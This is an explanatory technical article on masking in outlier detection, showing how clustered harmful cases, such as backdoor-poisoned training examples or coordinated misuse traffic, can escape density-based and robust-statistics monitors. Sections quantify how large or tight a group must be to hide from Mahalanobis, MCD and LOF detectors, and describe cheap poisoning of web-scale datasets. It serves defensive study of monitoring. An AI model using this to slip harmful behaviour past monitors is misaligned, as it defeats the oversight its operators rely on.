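# Masking: how small groups of harmful AI behaviour can hide from density-based monitors

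## How a group of harmful cases can look normal

Masking is a failure of outlier detection in which unusual cases escape notice because other unusual cases are present. *Outlier Detection with Cluster Catch Digraphs* (2024) describes it in terms of distance, with an outlier hidden by similar outliers close to it. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) cites discussions of masking going back to 1974, the earliest in a founding text of robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad values cannot ruin.

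The same failure can affect tools that search for harmful behaviour in AI systems. A density-based monitor scores each case by how few close neighbours it has, and flags the cases with the fewest. This suits harmful cases that are scattered, but if they resemble one another, each has others nearby and may get an ordinary score.

### From inputs to scores

Monitors work on embeddings because comparing two photographs pixel by pixel, or two conversations letter by letter, is a poor way to judge how similar they are. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an input, with similar inputs lying close together. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) works with CLIP, a method for training models on images paired with captions. CLIP trains one network to encode images and another to encode captions. Training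 moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch, and pairs with similar content end up in the same region.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, instead used activations, the numbers a classifier computes internally to reach an answer. They took these from the last hidden layer, just before the output. A company that monitors a chatbot can similarly embed a single message, a whole conversation or a conversation summary.

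Each case is now a point, so the monitor can measure distances between cases. The simplest score is the distance from a case to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the operator picks k, the neighbourhood size. A long distance means the area around the case is sparse. Other scores, such as the local outlier factor (LOF), compare the density around a case with the density around its neighbours. The operator sets a threshold and inspects or deletes the cases that score above it. Because the score measures isolation rather than harm, it works as a monitor for harm only to the extent that harmful cases are isolated.

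### Why harmful cases resemble one another

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. Chen and colleagues describe an attack on a street-sign classifier in which the attackers added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to the training data and labelled them as speed limits. The trained model classified ordinary stop signs correctly, but classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. Adding the signature to a positive review was then enough to make the trained model classify it as negative.

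The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that an attacker has altered. Huang and colleagues report that a rate of 0.01% is enough for an almost perfect attack on CLIP, whereas attacks on classifiers trained with labels generally need 1% to 10%. They could obtain 2.3 million image-caption pairs for their experiments, so 0.01% is about 230 pairs. An attacker could realistically get that many into a data set, because the curators of web-scale collections typically keep only a list of links, and anyone who buys an expired domain controls what the links to it return.

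Triggered examples tend to land close together because they share the trigger and training amplifies it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) explains that training does this because the trigger alone is a strong clue to the label, and that the amplified signal moves poisoned inputs away from clean ones in the learned representation. Chen and colleagues similarly explain that a poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign receive the same label for different reasons, and the activations reflect the difference. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers separate poorly from clean data. Its example is a single altered pixel in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs.

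Coordinated misuse is the use of many accounts or sessions together for one forbidden purpose, such as mass-producing scam messages. Its traffic is often repetitive because one operator writes a script and many accounts run it with small changes. Network security has a similar problem. In *Should I Raise the Red Flag?*, a survey of anomaly scoring, Zohrevand and Glässer (2019) warn that anomalies may cluster if most attacks prompt the same type of reaction in the system. Detectors built on rarity normally do well when anomalies make up 1% to 10% of the data, they add, but may fail against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests and can make up more than 30%.

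Prompts from a scam campaign may not cluster as tightly as backdoor examples. A backdoor attacker has to use a consistent trigger so that the model learns it, whereas a scam operator does not need common wording and could have a language model rephrase every prompt. How tightly the scam prompts cluster has to be measured, and will depend on whether the embedding captures wording or purpose.

### Masking and swamping in numbers

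Masking is easiest to see with single numbers. The standard test for one outlier takes the value farthest from the mean and divides its distance from the mean by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If the result exceeds a cutoff, which depends on the number of values, the test declares an outlier. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, apply it to ten values, here in ascending order:

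2.1, 2.1, 2.3, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.6, 8.2, 8.3

The values 8.2 and 8.3 are clearly outliers, but the test flags neither when both are present. If one is removed, the test flags the other.

| Values tested | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest score | Cutoff | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 3.54 | 2.49 | 1.91 (for 8.3) | 2.29 | no outlier |
| Without 8.3 | 3.01 | 1.95 | 2.65 (for 8.2) | 2.22 | 8.2 is an outlier |
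| Without 8.2 | 3.02 | 1.99 | 2.65 (for 8.3) | 2.22 | 8.3 is an outlier |

Each extreme value pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, and the test then uses that mean and standard deviation to score the other extreme value. The median resists this because it has a high breakdown point, meaning that nearly half of the data must be corrupted before it can move arbitrarily far. With scores based on medians, 8.2 and 8.3 both score about 26, above the suggested cutoff of 3.5.

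One outlier can prevent a test from detecting another. GraphPad's *The problem of masking* shows this with two lists that differ by a single value. The first list has eleven values, and its only outlier scores 2.80, above the cutoff of 2.35, so the test detects it. The second list adds another extreme value, which raises the standard deviation from 33.4 to 41.8. The top score falls to 2.06, below the new cutoff of 2.41, so the test detects neither outlier.

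Masking also occurs in longer lists of values. NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, uses 54 values with three high ones at the end: 5.34, 5.42 and 6.01. The largest scores 3.118, below the cutoff of 3.158, so an analyst who tests for one outlier at a time stops at the first step and reports none. A procedure that removes up to ten values before it decides finds all three, because the score for 5.34 exceeds its cutoff once the other two are removed. In simulations with 2,000 samples per scenario, *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found that masking was more of a problem when the large values were densely clustered than when they were dispersed.

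A density-based monitor does not use an overall mean, so masking has to arise another way. If we score each of the same ten values by the distance to its nearest neighbour, 8.2 scores 0.1 because its nearest neighbour is 8.3. The ordinary value 2.4 also scores 0.1, so 8.2 looks normal. If we use the distance to the second-nearest neighbour instead, 8.2 scores 5.6, while no ordinary value scores above 0.2. Using the second-nearest neighbour therefore prevents two harmful cases from masking each other.

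Swamping is the opposite error, in which a test wrongly flags normal cases because outliers have distorted the standard of comparison. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate it with eleven measurements of the strength of gear teeth. The lowest, 1958, is a true outlier, and the next lowest, 2185, is ordinary. Suppose an analyst suspects both and tests them as a pair, using a test that measures how much of the total variation, as a sum of squares, remains after both are removed. About 25% remains, which is below the 27% cutoff, so the test flags both. Yet removing 1958 accounts for about nine tenths of the reduction. Among the other ten values, 2185 is only 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, which is not unusual.

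Zohrevand and Glässer describe how, in more than one dimension, a group of outliers can pull the estimated centre towards itself and make normal cases look far from it, an effect called swamping. Reviewers have limited time, so a monitor that raises more false alarms than they can check may conceal an attack as well as one that raises no alarms at all.

### Contaminated data or a trusted reference set

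All these examples look for outliers in the same data that supply the standard of comparison. A monitor can instead compare each new case with a trusted reference set of data known to be clean. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, calls the search within contaminated data "outlier detection" and the comparison with clean data "novelty detection". According to the manual, outliers in contaminated data "cannot form a dense cluster", because the available methods assume that they lie in sparse regions. When the training data are clean, outliers can form a dense cluster as long as it lies in a region where the clean data are sparse.

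If the eight ordinary values among the ten serve as the reference, their mean is 2.36 and their standard deviation is 0.20, so both 8.2 and 8.3 lie more than 29 standard deviations from the mean. A thousand more values near 8.2 would not change this, because new cases are never added to the reference. NIST's *Grubbs Test* describes a partial version of this remedy from classical statistics, in which the analyst can take the standard deviation from independent data.

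Clean data are hard to get and to keep clean. Chen and colleagues point out that some earlier backdoor defences needed 10,000 to 60,000 verified examples for MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. Data scraped from the web seldom come with a comparable verified set. Normal use of a live service also changes, so the monitor's operator must refresh the reference set, and every refresh may let harmful traffic in. Zohrevand and Glässer sketch an attacker who exploits this by feeding fake data to a self-adjusting detector. Each fake item is within the accepted range, but together they move the threshold far enough for the real attack to pass. The detector is then working with contaminated data, even if it started with clean data.

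### How to measure success

Most experiments on these detectors report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random normal one. A detector that scores cases at random would have an AUC of about 50%. With two harmful and eight normal cases there are sixteen pairs, and if the harmful case scores higher in twelve of them, the AUC is 75%.

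An AUC below 50% means that the detector tends to rate harmful cases as more ordinary than normal ones, and at 0% the ranking is perfectly reversed. Strong masking should produce such values, because cases in a very tight group are closer to their neighbours than normal cases are. But a low AUC does not prove masking, since the detector might do just as badly on a single harmful case if the embedding places it in the middle of normal data. To establish masking, an experimenter has to vary the number of harmful cases, or how close together they lie, and show that the score of a given case changes as a result.

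A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when poisoned examples are rare. If 100 of a million examples are poisoned, a threshold that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 10,000 false alarms.

### Two opposed expectations

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the fact that harmful cases resemble one another. Zohrevand and Glässer state without qualification that density-based methods cannot detect tightly clustered anomalies. Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, more cautiously distinguish isolated anomalies from clustered ones and link the clustered kind closely to masking. On this view, grouping hides harmful cases, and an attacker can make them harder to detect by adding more similar ones. Huang and colleagues' results on real embeddings give some support to this view. As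 the poisoning rate rose, the distances between poisoned examples and their neighbours shrank sharply, while those for clean examples hardly changed.

Chen and colleagues detect harmful examples by how they group together. They take all training examples with a given label and split their activations into two clusters. In their experiments, poisoned examples went into a different cluster from the legitimate ones more than 99% of the time, while clean classes tended to split roughly in half. An unusually small cluster is therefore a sign of poison. The method needs no trusted data, but it requires an assumption about how much of a class an attacker could have altered, and a trigger strong enough to separate the groups.

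Both expectations can hold for the same data set, because the methods detect different things. A neighbour-distance score flags points with empty surroundings, which members of a compact group do not have. A clustering method detects compact minorities, so a single poisoned example would give it little to detect. The dispute is therefore about when each expectation holds, which depends on how large the group is compared with k, how far it lies from normal data, and whether the standard of comparison includes the group itself.

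Several kinds of evidence bear on these conditions. Mathematical theory can establish how a given score must behave when a group reaches a certain size, but not whether real harmful cases form such groups. In simulations, researchers can vary size and tightness one at a time, but they also choose the shape of the data. Backdoor experiments use embeddings from trained models, and the experimenters know exactly which examples are poisoned because they poisoned them. Real attackers may choose other triggers and poisoning rates. Studies of language models and groups of agents are closer to the systems companies now deploy, though the harmful behaviour in them is usually staged. Company reports on misuse describe real adversaries, but they cover only the campaigns the company caught, so they cannot show what share its monitors missed.

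## Theory: distance from the centre and breakdown points

The simplest way to judge whether an embedding is unusual is to compare it with one centre and one measure of spread for the whole data set. If normal cases form a single cloud that thins out steadily from the middle, distance from the centre ranks them by density. A monitor that uses this distance is therefore density-based and assumes the data has that shape. The mathematics is simple enough to work out exactly when a group masks itself. The conditions are different for detectors that compare each case with its k nearest neighbours.

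### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance is the distance of a case from the mean, scaled by the data's spread in each direction. Suppose embeddings have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A case 4 units from the mean in the first direction is 2 standard deviations away, while a case 4 units away in the second is 8. If a case is displaced by 4 units in both, the squares add up to 4 + 64 = 68, and its Mahalanobis distance is the square root, about 8.2. The general formula is

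d² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

where x is the case, m is the mean and S is the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Multiplying by the inverse of S does the rescaling, even when the cloud is stretched diagonally.

For bell-shaped (Gaussian) data in p dimensions, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average is p. Analysts usually flag cases above its 97.5% point, which is about 7.4 in two dimensions and 129.6 in 100. This rule flags 2.5% of clean data by design.

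### How a tight group masks itself

The following derivation is an illustration under idealised assumptions, not a published result. Assume that normal cases have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and that a harmful group making up a share e of the data sits at a single point at distance D.

The group pulls the overall mean towards itself by eD, so its own distance from the mean shrinks to (1 − e)D. It also inflates the variance along the line that joins it to the normal data. The normal cases contribute 1 − e to that variance, and the gap between the two groups contributes e(1 − e)D², which makes (1 − e)(1 + eD²) in total. Dividing the squared distance by the variance gives

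d² = (1 − e)D² / (1 + eD²)

As D grows, the numerator and denominator of this fraction grow at the same rate. The squared distance therefore approaches (1 − e)/e but never exceeds it, however far away the group lies.

| Group's share of the data | Distance when D = 5 | Distance when D = 10 | Distance when D = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
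| 10% | 2.5 | 2.9 | just under 3 | 3 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 2.0 | just under 2 | 2 |

A rule that flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean can never flag such a group once it makes up 10% of the data. The ceiling also explains the scores in Iglewicz and Hoaglin's example of ten values. Two of the ten are outliers, so their share is 20% and the ceiling is 2. The larger outlier scored 1.91.

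The ceiling above agrees with a known result for single outliers. *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection* (Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani, 2011) reproduces a 1963 formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks, under which no squared distance in a sample of n cases can exceed (n − 1)²/n. Setting e to 1/n in the ceiling gives n − 1, and the small difference comes from dividing by n − 1 instead of n when computing the variance.

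More dimensions make masking easier, because the cutoff has to allow for ordinary variation in all of them, while a point-like group stands out in only one direction. The group's squared distance is at most (1 − e)/e. In 100 dimensions, this falls below the cutoff of 129.6 once e exceeds 1/130.6, or about 0.8% of the data. In a data set of 10,000 cases, 77 identical harmful ones are enough to hide at any distance. Nearer groups need fewer members. At 15 standard deviations, a lone case would be a clear outlier, but a group hides once it makes up about 0.33% of the data.

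Real harmful cases are rarely identical. If the group is as wide as the normal data in the other 99 directions, those directions add an average of 99 to a member's squared distance. That leaves 30.6 of the cutoff for the direction towards the group, so the average member falls below the cutoff when the group's share reaches about 3.2%. Because members vary around that average, the rule still flags about half of them at that share. Even with the group extremely far away, the flagged fraction falls from about 91% at a share of 2% to 20% at 5% and 7% at 10%. Masking is therefore gradual for a wide group, whereas the members of a point-like group all fall below the cutoff at the same share. Backdoored examples with a common trigger but different content probably lie between these two cases.

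Masking of this kind also happens in measured data. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) analyses 59 Italian wines of one type. With two chemical measurements per wine, classical distances show only three mild outliers, while distances based on a robust centre and spread show eight. With all 13 measurements, seven wines, or 12% of the sample, clearly stand out in the robust analysis, but the classical analysis flags none of them. If those seven wines had identical measurements, their squared classical distance could not exceed 7.4, which is below the cutoff of 24.7.

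### The same distortion swamps normal cases

The average squared Mahalanobis distance over a data set equals the number of dimensions, provided the mean and covariance are computed from the same data. If the harmful group scores below that average, the normal cases must, on average, score above it.

In the earlier example of a point-like group in 100 dimensions, with a share of 5% and a very large D, the group's members have a squared distance of 19. They count towards the size of the data set but add no variation in the other 99 directions, so the covariance matrix understates the spread there by 5%. This raises the average squared distance of normal cases from 100 to about 104 and roughly doubles the share of them above the cutoff, from 2.5% to 5.1%. At a group share of 10%, 11% of normal cases exceed the cutoff. With 10,000 cases, 1,000 of them harmful, a reviewer would then receive about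 990 normal cases and no harmful ones.

The same distortion occurs when analysts fit a line instead of estimating a centre. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) illustrates how contaminated cases pull a regression towards themselves, making regular observations look anomalous.

The inflated variance that hides the group can also reveal it, because an analyst who searches for directions of unusually large variance may find the one that leads to the group. The covariance filters that researchers have tried on real backdoors rely on this.

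### Breakdown points of estimators

The mean and covariance fail here because a small share of the data can shift them without limit. David Donoho and Peter Huber introduced the finite-sample breakdown point to measure this weakness. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines it for a sample of n cases as the smallest fraction k/n for which altering k cases can push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n because altering one case is enough, while the median has a breakdown point of about one half.

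An estimate of spread can break down in two ways, which Hubert and colleagues call explosion and implosion. In explosion, the spread in some direction becomes arbitrarily large, which leads to masking because dividing by a huge spread makes every distance small. In implosion, the spread in some direction shrinks towards zero, which exaggerates distances and can make normal cases look like outliers, an effect known as swamping.

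An estimate of the centre cannot have a breakdown point above about one half if adding the same amount to every value also adds that amount to the estimate. Suppose we raise three of six values by a huge amount L, then lower all six by L. The second step returns the three raised values to where they began and leaves the other three L below where they began. After each step, three values differ from the original set, so an estimate that could tolerate three bad values out of six would have to stay near its original answer both times. But the second step must lower the estimate by L, so it cannot be near that answer after both steps.

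The ceiling of one half applies to the worst case, because the argument for it assumes that the bad data can imitate the good data exactly. Davies and Gather point out that an analyst may sometimes find a structured signal, such as points very close to a straight line, even when 99% of the data are noise.

### Breakdown points of detection rules

A monitor's operator cares more about which cases the rule flags than about the estimate. In *The identification of multiple outliers*, Davies and Gather (1993) define an outlier as a case in a region where, under a model of the good cases, a good case would almost never fall. The usual choice shrinks this region as the data set grows, to keep a fixed probability, such as 95%, that no good case falls into it.

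In *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures*, Schultze and Pawlitschko follow Davies and Gather in describing two breakdown points for outlier identification rules. The masking breakdown point is the smallest fraction of outliers that can make a rule miss an arbitrarily large outlier. The swamping breakdown point is the smallest fraction that can make it declare a non-outlying observation an arbitrarily large outlier. Many rules reach one half on both. Schultze and Pawlitschko note that higher values are possible in theory, but dismiss them because a sample with more than 50% outliers "makes no sense".

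In their 1993 paper, Davies and Gather show that two families of rules, those based on robust statistics and those that use outward testing, attain the highest possible breakdown points. Outward testing starts with the least extreme suspected outlier and moves to more extreme ones. A more detailed worst-case analysis favours the robust rules.

Schultze and Pawlitschko give proofs for exponentially distributed lifetimes, where only very long lifetimes are suspicious. The classical test divides the longest lifetime by the mean. If a share e of the values sits at one point and that point moves off to infinity, this ratio approaches 1/e but cannot exceed it, the same kind of ceiling as for the Mahalanobis distance. They also prove that placing all the outliers at one point is the worst case for this test.

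The test's cutoff grows slowly with sample size. For 1,000 lifetimes it is about 9.9 times the mean, so a group making up about 10% of the sample can hide at any distance. For a million lifetimes it is about 16.8 times the mean, and 6% is enough. The masking breakdown point therefore tends to zero as the sample grows. If the analyst divides by a suitably scaled median instead of the mean, the breakdown point is one half.

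For swamping, by contrast, Schultze and Pawlitschko prove a breakdown point of at least one half in this setting, even for the test that uses the mean. Long lifetimes only enlarge the mean, which makes ordinary values look less extreme. A rule that is easy to mask can therefore be hard to swamp, so one breakdown point cannot be inferred from the other.

If the estimates of the centre and the spread both stay within fixed bounds whatever the bad cases do, an outlier that moves off to infinity must eventually pass any fixed cutoff for distance from the centre divided by spread. A rule of this kind can therefore suffer masking breakdown only if one of its estimators breaks down first. Becker and Gather (1997) study this link for data with several dimensions in *The Masking Breakdown Point of Multivariate Outlier Identification Rules*. In *The largest nonidentifiable outlier*, Becker and Gather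 (2000) summarise their result that estimators with a high breakdown point protect well against masking breakdown.

### The minimum covariance determinant, step by step

The median has no single obvious counterpart in many dimensions. A widely used robust estimator is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which looks for the most compact majority of the data and ignores the rest. The determinant of a covariance matrix measures the volume of the cloud it describes. According to Hubert and colleagues, the method works as follows:

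1. Choose a number h between half of the cases and all of them.
2. Among all subsets of h cases, find the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant.
3. Take the mean of that subset as the centre. Take its covariance matrix as the spread, and multiply it by a correction factor, because the innermost cases understate the spread of the whole.
4. Compute every case's distance from this centre, drop the cases above the 97.5% cutoff, and estimate the mean and covariance again from those that remain.

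Trying every subset is feasible only for tiny data sets. The usual algorithm, FastMCD, starts from p + 1 random cases and computes their mean and covariance. It then keeps the h cases nearest to that mean, measured by Mahalanobis distance, and repeats the calculation with them. Each repetition, called a C-step, never raises the determinant. The process may stop at a subset that is not the best overall, so the algorithm runs two C-steps from each of many random starts and continues only with the ten subsets that have the lowest determinants.

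Iglewicz and Hoaglin's ten values show how well this can work. With h = 6, the worst possible start is the two outliers, 8.2 and 8.3. The six values nearest to their mean are the outliers and 2.6, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.4, with a mean of 4.43. The six values nearest to 4.43 are 2.3, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.6, so both outliers drop out. Another step changes nothing. The centre is now 2.45 and the corrected standard deviation is 0.30, so 8.2 is about 19 standard deviations from the centre, while the lowest value, 2.1, is only 1.2 away.

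For data in general position, which rules out many cases lying on one flat surface, the breakdown point is the smaller of n − h + 1 and h − p, divided by n. With 1,000 cases in 100 dimensions, h = 550 gives 45%, while h = 750 gives 25%. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five cases per dimension. Robustness also reduces precision. When h is half the data in ten dimensions, the raw estimates of variance are 20.5% as efficient as the classical ones, although the reweighting in step 4 raises this to 82%.

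Once the centre and spread are estimated robustly, the difficulty is in setting the cutoff. Cerioli and colleagues warn that the chi-squared cutoff can be very inaccurate for robust distances even in moderately large samples, which adds false alarms. Testing each case separately adds more. *Error rates for multivariate outlier detection*, by Cerioli and Farcomeni, reports simulations with 2,000 cases in 50 dimensions and 20 real outliers. A rule that stopped correcting for the number of tests once it had found an outlier wrongly flagged about 94 clean cases. A rule that capped the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases wrongly flagged fewer than one on average. The strictest correction limits the chance of even a single false alarm, but it has so little power to detect outliers that Cerioli and Farcomeni warn its consequences may come close to those of masking.

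All these cutoffs assume Gaussian data. Filzmoser (2005), in *Identification of Multivariate Outliers*, simulated 200 cases in five dimensions, with 10% outliers and clean data that had heavier tails than a Gaussian. The standard rule, with MCD estimates and a 97.5% chi-squared cutoff, caught every outlier but also flagged 20% of the clean cases. Embeddings may not be Gaussian, so a monitor's operator would have to set the cutoff from data rather than from a chi-squared table.

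### Why tight groups remain hard

A high breakdown point guarantees only that outliers become visible when they are far enough away, and the distance required may be large. Rocke and Woodruff (1996), in *Identification of Outliers in Multivariate Data*, examine why outliers are hard to detect and why detection gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, in *Robustness and Outliers*, cite them for the observation that the most harmful outliers are often those that cluster together.

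The definition of the MCD suggests why. The method prefers subsets with a small volume, and a tight group offers exactly that. Suppose that a point-like group makes up a share f of the chosen subset and lies at distance D from the rest, which has variance 1. The determinant of the subset's covariance matrix is then

(1 − f)ᵖ (1 + fD²)

The second factor is the price of stretching the cloud towards the group. The first is the reward for having fewer cases that vary in the other directions, and it becomes more generous with every extra dimension. When the product is below 1, the subset that includes the group beats a subset of normal cases. Consider a group with 5% of the data, which makes f = 10% if h is half the data:

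| Dimensions | Distance at which a lone outlier passes the 97.5% cutoff | Distance up to which the MCD prefers to include the group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | about 4.3 |
| 30 | 6.9 | about 15 |
| 100 | 11.4 | about 610 |

The calculation is again simplified. It ignores that both subsets omit the outermost normal cases, and accounting for this would raise all three figures in the last column. In ten dimensions, the MCD absorbs such a group only when the group is barely outlying, but in 30 dimensions it also absorbs groups that lie well outside the normal data. An absorbed group has a squared distance of at most 9, so it falls below the cutoff. Step 4 cannot correct this because it keeps every case below the cutoff.

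This is consistent with the breakdown point of nearly one half. The group cannot move the estimate arbitrarily far, because the MCD excludes the group beyond a certain distance. But a monitor in 100 dimensions would miss the group at any distance likely to occur. Tight groups at a moderate distance are hard to detect because the MCD tends to include compact groups unless they are far away.

If the group is as wide as the normal data in the other directions, including it no longer reduces the volume, so the best subset leaves it out. The algorithm still has to find that subset. Filzmoser reports that with 1,000 cases in 30 dimensions and wide groups of very distant outliers, FastMCD gave the correct solution for up to 24% outliers. The formula for the breakdown point allows 48.5%. Part of the gap probably comes from the random starts, because with 24% outliers the chance that 31 random cases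 are all clean is about one in 5,000.

Some methods deal with clusters directly. Jobe and Pokojovy first use a clustering algorithm to filter out potential masking points, then apply a reweighted MCD. In their simulations, this detected outliers better than the most robust existing procedures. Cerioli and colleagues favour the Forward Search, which begins with a small, robustly chosen subset and enlarges it step by step, usually by one case. As long as the subset contains no outliers, an outlier just outside it has a large distance, and a plot of these distances peaks before that outlier enters. When several cases enter at once and others leave, a cluster of outliers may be the cause.

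### How far away an outlier can hide

The "largest nonidentifiable outlier" is the most extreme outlier that a rule can still miss when the share of bad data is below the masking breakdown point. Becker and Gather used simulations to find how far from the centre they could place outliers before different robust rules detected them. They compared the MCD with the minimum volume ellipsoid and S-estimators. All three methods can have a high breakdown point, but according to Filzmoser, the MCD generally led to the worst results in that comparison.

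For exponential lifetimes, Schultze and Pawlitschko prove that, in large samples, the distance at which detection becomes certain equals the ideal cutoff multiplied by the largest factor by which outliers can inflate the estimate of scale, a distortion statisticians call bias. For the rule that uses the median, this factor is 1.17 when 10% of the data are bad, 1.4 at 20% and 2.6 at 40%, and it becomes infinite only at 50%. For the mean, the factor is infinite at any positive share of bad data, because a single distant group can inflate the mean without limit.

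Bias matters more than breakdown for embeddings because many systems scale them to length 1. Two such embeddings can never be more than 2 apart, so no harmful group can push the mean arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather note in their 2005 paper that knowing the range of values in advance can raise the breakdown point to 1. A bounded estimate of the centre would therefore count as perfectly robust if judged by its breakdown point alone.

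Bounding the embeddings does almost nothing to prevent masking, because normal data occupy a small part of the permitted range. Suppose that normal embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.05 in some direction and that a point-like group lies 1 unit away, or 20 standard deviations (D = 20). If the group makes up 1% of the data, it moves the mean by only a fifth of a standard deviation, but it more than doubles the standard deviation in that direction. Measured with the new mean and standard deviation, the group's distance falls from 20 to 8.9. The cutoff in 100 dimensions is 11.4, so the rule misses the group.

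### When normal data already form groups

A single centre and spread describe most services poorly. Users of a chatbot may write code, translate letters or ask for recipes, and each activity may form its own region in the embedding. A single ellipse around all these regions also covers the empty space between them. If two equally large normal groups lie at −5 and +5, a harmful group at 0 lies on the mean.

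García-Escudero and colleagues call such cases "bridge points". They are not outliers in any single coordinate, and the standard robust tools for multivariate data cannot detect them. A robust estimator may even make swamping worse. If no single normal activity accounts for half the data, the MCD has to build its majority from several activities and may treat the rest as outliers.

The natural remedy is to estimate several centres. K-means, a common clustering method, assigns each case to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its cases, then repeats both steps until nothing changes. García-Escudero and colleagues show that one remote outlier can form a cluster by itself and cause two normal groups to merge. At every step, trimmed K-means leaves out a fixed share of the cases, those farthest from their nearest centre. In their illustration, with 10% of the cases trimmed,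 it finds three main groups despite scattered outliers or bridge points.

The operator has to choose K and the trimmed share in advance, and a harmful group may be large enough to get its own centre. More flexible versions, which let each group have its own shape, have the MCD's problem in an extreme form. Without restrictions, a cluster can shrink to a single point, so its volume goes to zero and the quality score becomes infinite. The TCLUST method prevents this by limiting the ratio between the largest and smallest cluster spreads.

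Added data may destroy one group and leave the others intact, so a single breakdown point for the whole analysis is not very informative in this setting. Hennig (2008), in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, therefore treats robustness as a property of each cluster. He adds points to the data, repeats the clustering, and compares the original cluster with the most similar one in the new result. The dissolution point is a version of the breakdown point based on this comparison. A monitor could thus keep a reliable description of its most common traffic but lose that of a small normal group, whose users would then face false alarms.

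### When bad data are the majority

When more than half the data is harmful, no method can guarantee a single reliable estimate of the centre, because the harmful majority can imitate normal data and make the normal cases look like the outliers. This could matter for a narrow slice of traffic, such as one hour of requests during an attack. List-decodable estimation instead returns a short list of candidate centres, typically a small multiple of 1/a, where a is the minimum share of good data. Under assumptions about the spread of the good data, it guarantees that at least one candidate is close to the true centre. With 20% good data, the list might contain five to a few dozen candidates. The operator cannot tell from the data alone which one is right, and needs outside information, such as a few cases from a trusted reference set.

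## Theory: detectors that compare each case with its neighbours

A detector that compares each case only with its nearest neighbours needs no overall centre, so it can handle a service whose normal traffic forms many separate groups. A distant harmful group also cannot distort the standard of comparison for the whole data set. But the group can still hide if it is large enough that each member's nearest neighbours are all inside the group.

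### From k-distance to the local outlier factor

A monitor that scores each case by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour uses one threshold for all cases, which works badly when some normal traffic is denser than the rest. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues illustrate this in *LOF* (2000) with a loose cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100 and two outliers. One outlier lies just outside the dense cluster, closer to it than neighbouring points in the loose cluster usually are to each other. Any threshold low enough to flag this outlier would also flag the whole loose cluster.

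The local outlier factor (LOF) avoids this by comparing local densities. Breunig and colleagues define it in four steps. Here d(p, o) is the distance between cases p and o, and a case does not count as its own neighbour.

1. k-distance(p) is the distance from p to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. The reachability distance from p to a neighbour o is reach-dist(p, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}.
3. The local reachability density is lrd(p) = 1 / (the mean of reach-dist(p, o) over p's neighbours).
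4. LOF(p) is the mean of lrd(o) / lrd(p) over the same neighbours.

The second step replaces very short distances with the neighbour's own k-distance, which evens out random variation among cases that lie close together. A LOF of about 1 means a case's surroundings are as dense as its neighbours'. A much higher value marks an outlier.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin's ten values, with outliers at 8.2 and 8.3, show how much LOF depends on k. With k = 1, 8.2 and 8.3 are each other's only neighbour. They have the same density, so each gets a LOF of exactly 1. With k = 2, the neighbours of 8.2 are 8.3 and the two ordinary values of 2.6, which tie for second place. The reachability distance from 8.2 to 8.3 is now 5.7, although they are only 0.1 apart, because the second-nearest neighbour of 8.3 is 5.7 away. The density around 8.2 falls to 0.18, compared with 10 around each 2.6, so the LOF of 8.2 rises to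 about 38.

Breunig and colleagues prove a general version of the first result. If the neighbours of a case, and the neighbours of those neighbours, all lie in the same group, then the LOF of the case is between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, where 1 + ε is the ratio of the largest to the smallest reachability distance in the group. If those distances range from 0.8 to 1, LOF must lie between 0.8 and 1.25. They wanted this property because it stops the detector from flagging cases deep inside a normal cluster, but it equally stops the detector from flagging cases deep inside a harmful one.

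### How k must compare with the size of the group

In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) ask why outlier detectors treat some groups of people unfairly, and one of their lemmas gives a rule for masking. It assumes m harmful cases and a larger set of normal ones. Neighbours within each set are on average a distance c apart, and the average distance between the two sets is a larger value, Δ. The lemma also assumes that k is smaller than the number of normal cases.

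If k is smaller than m, all the neighbours of a harmful case are harmful, so every reachability distance is about c and every density is about 1/c. LOF is then about 1 for both harmful and normal cases, so the detector cannot distinguish them.

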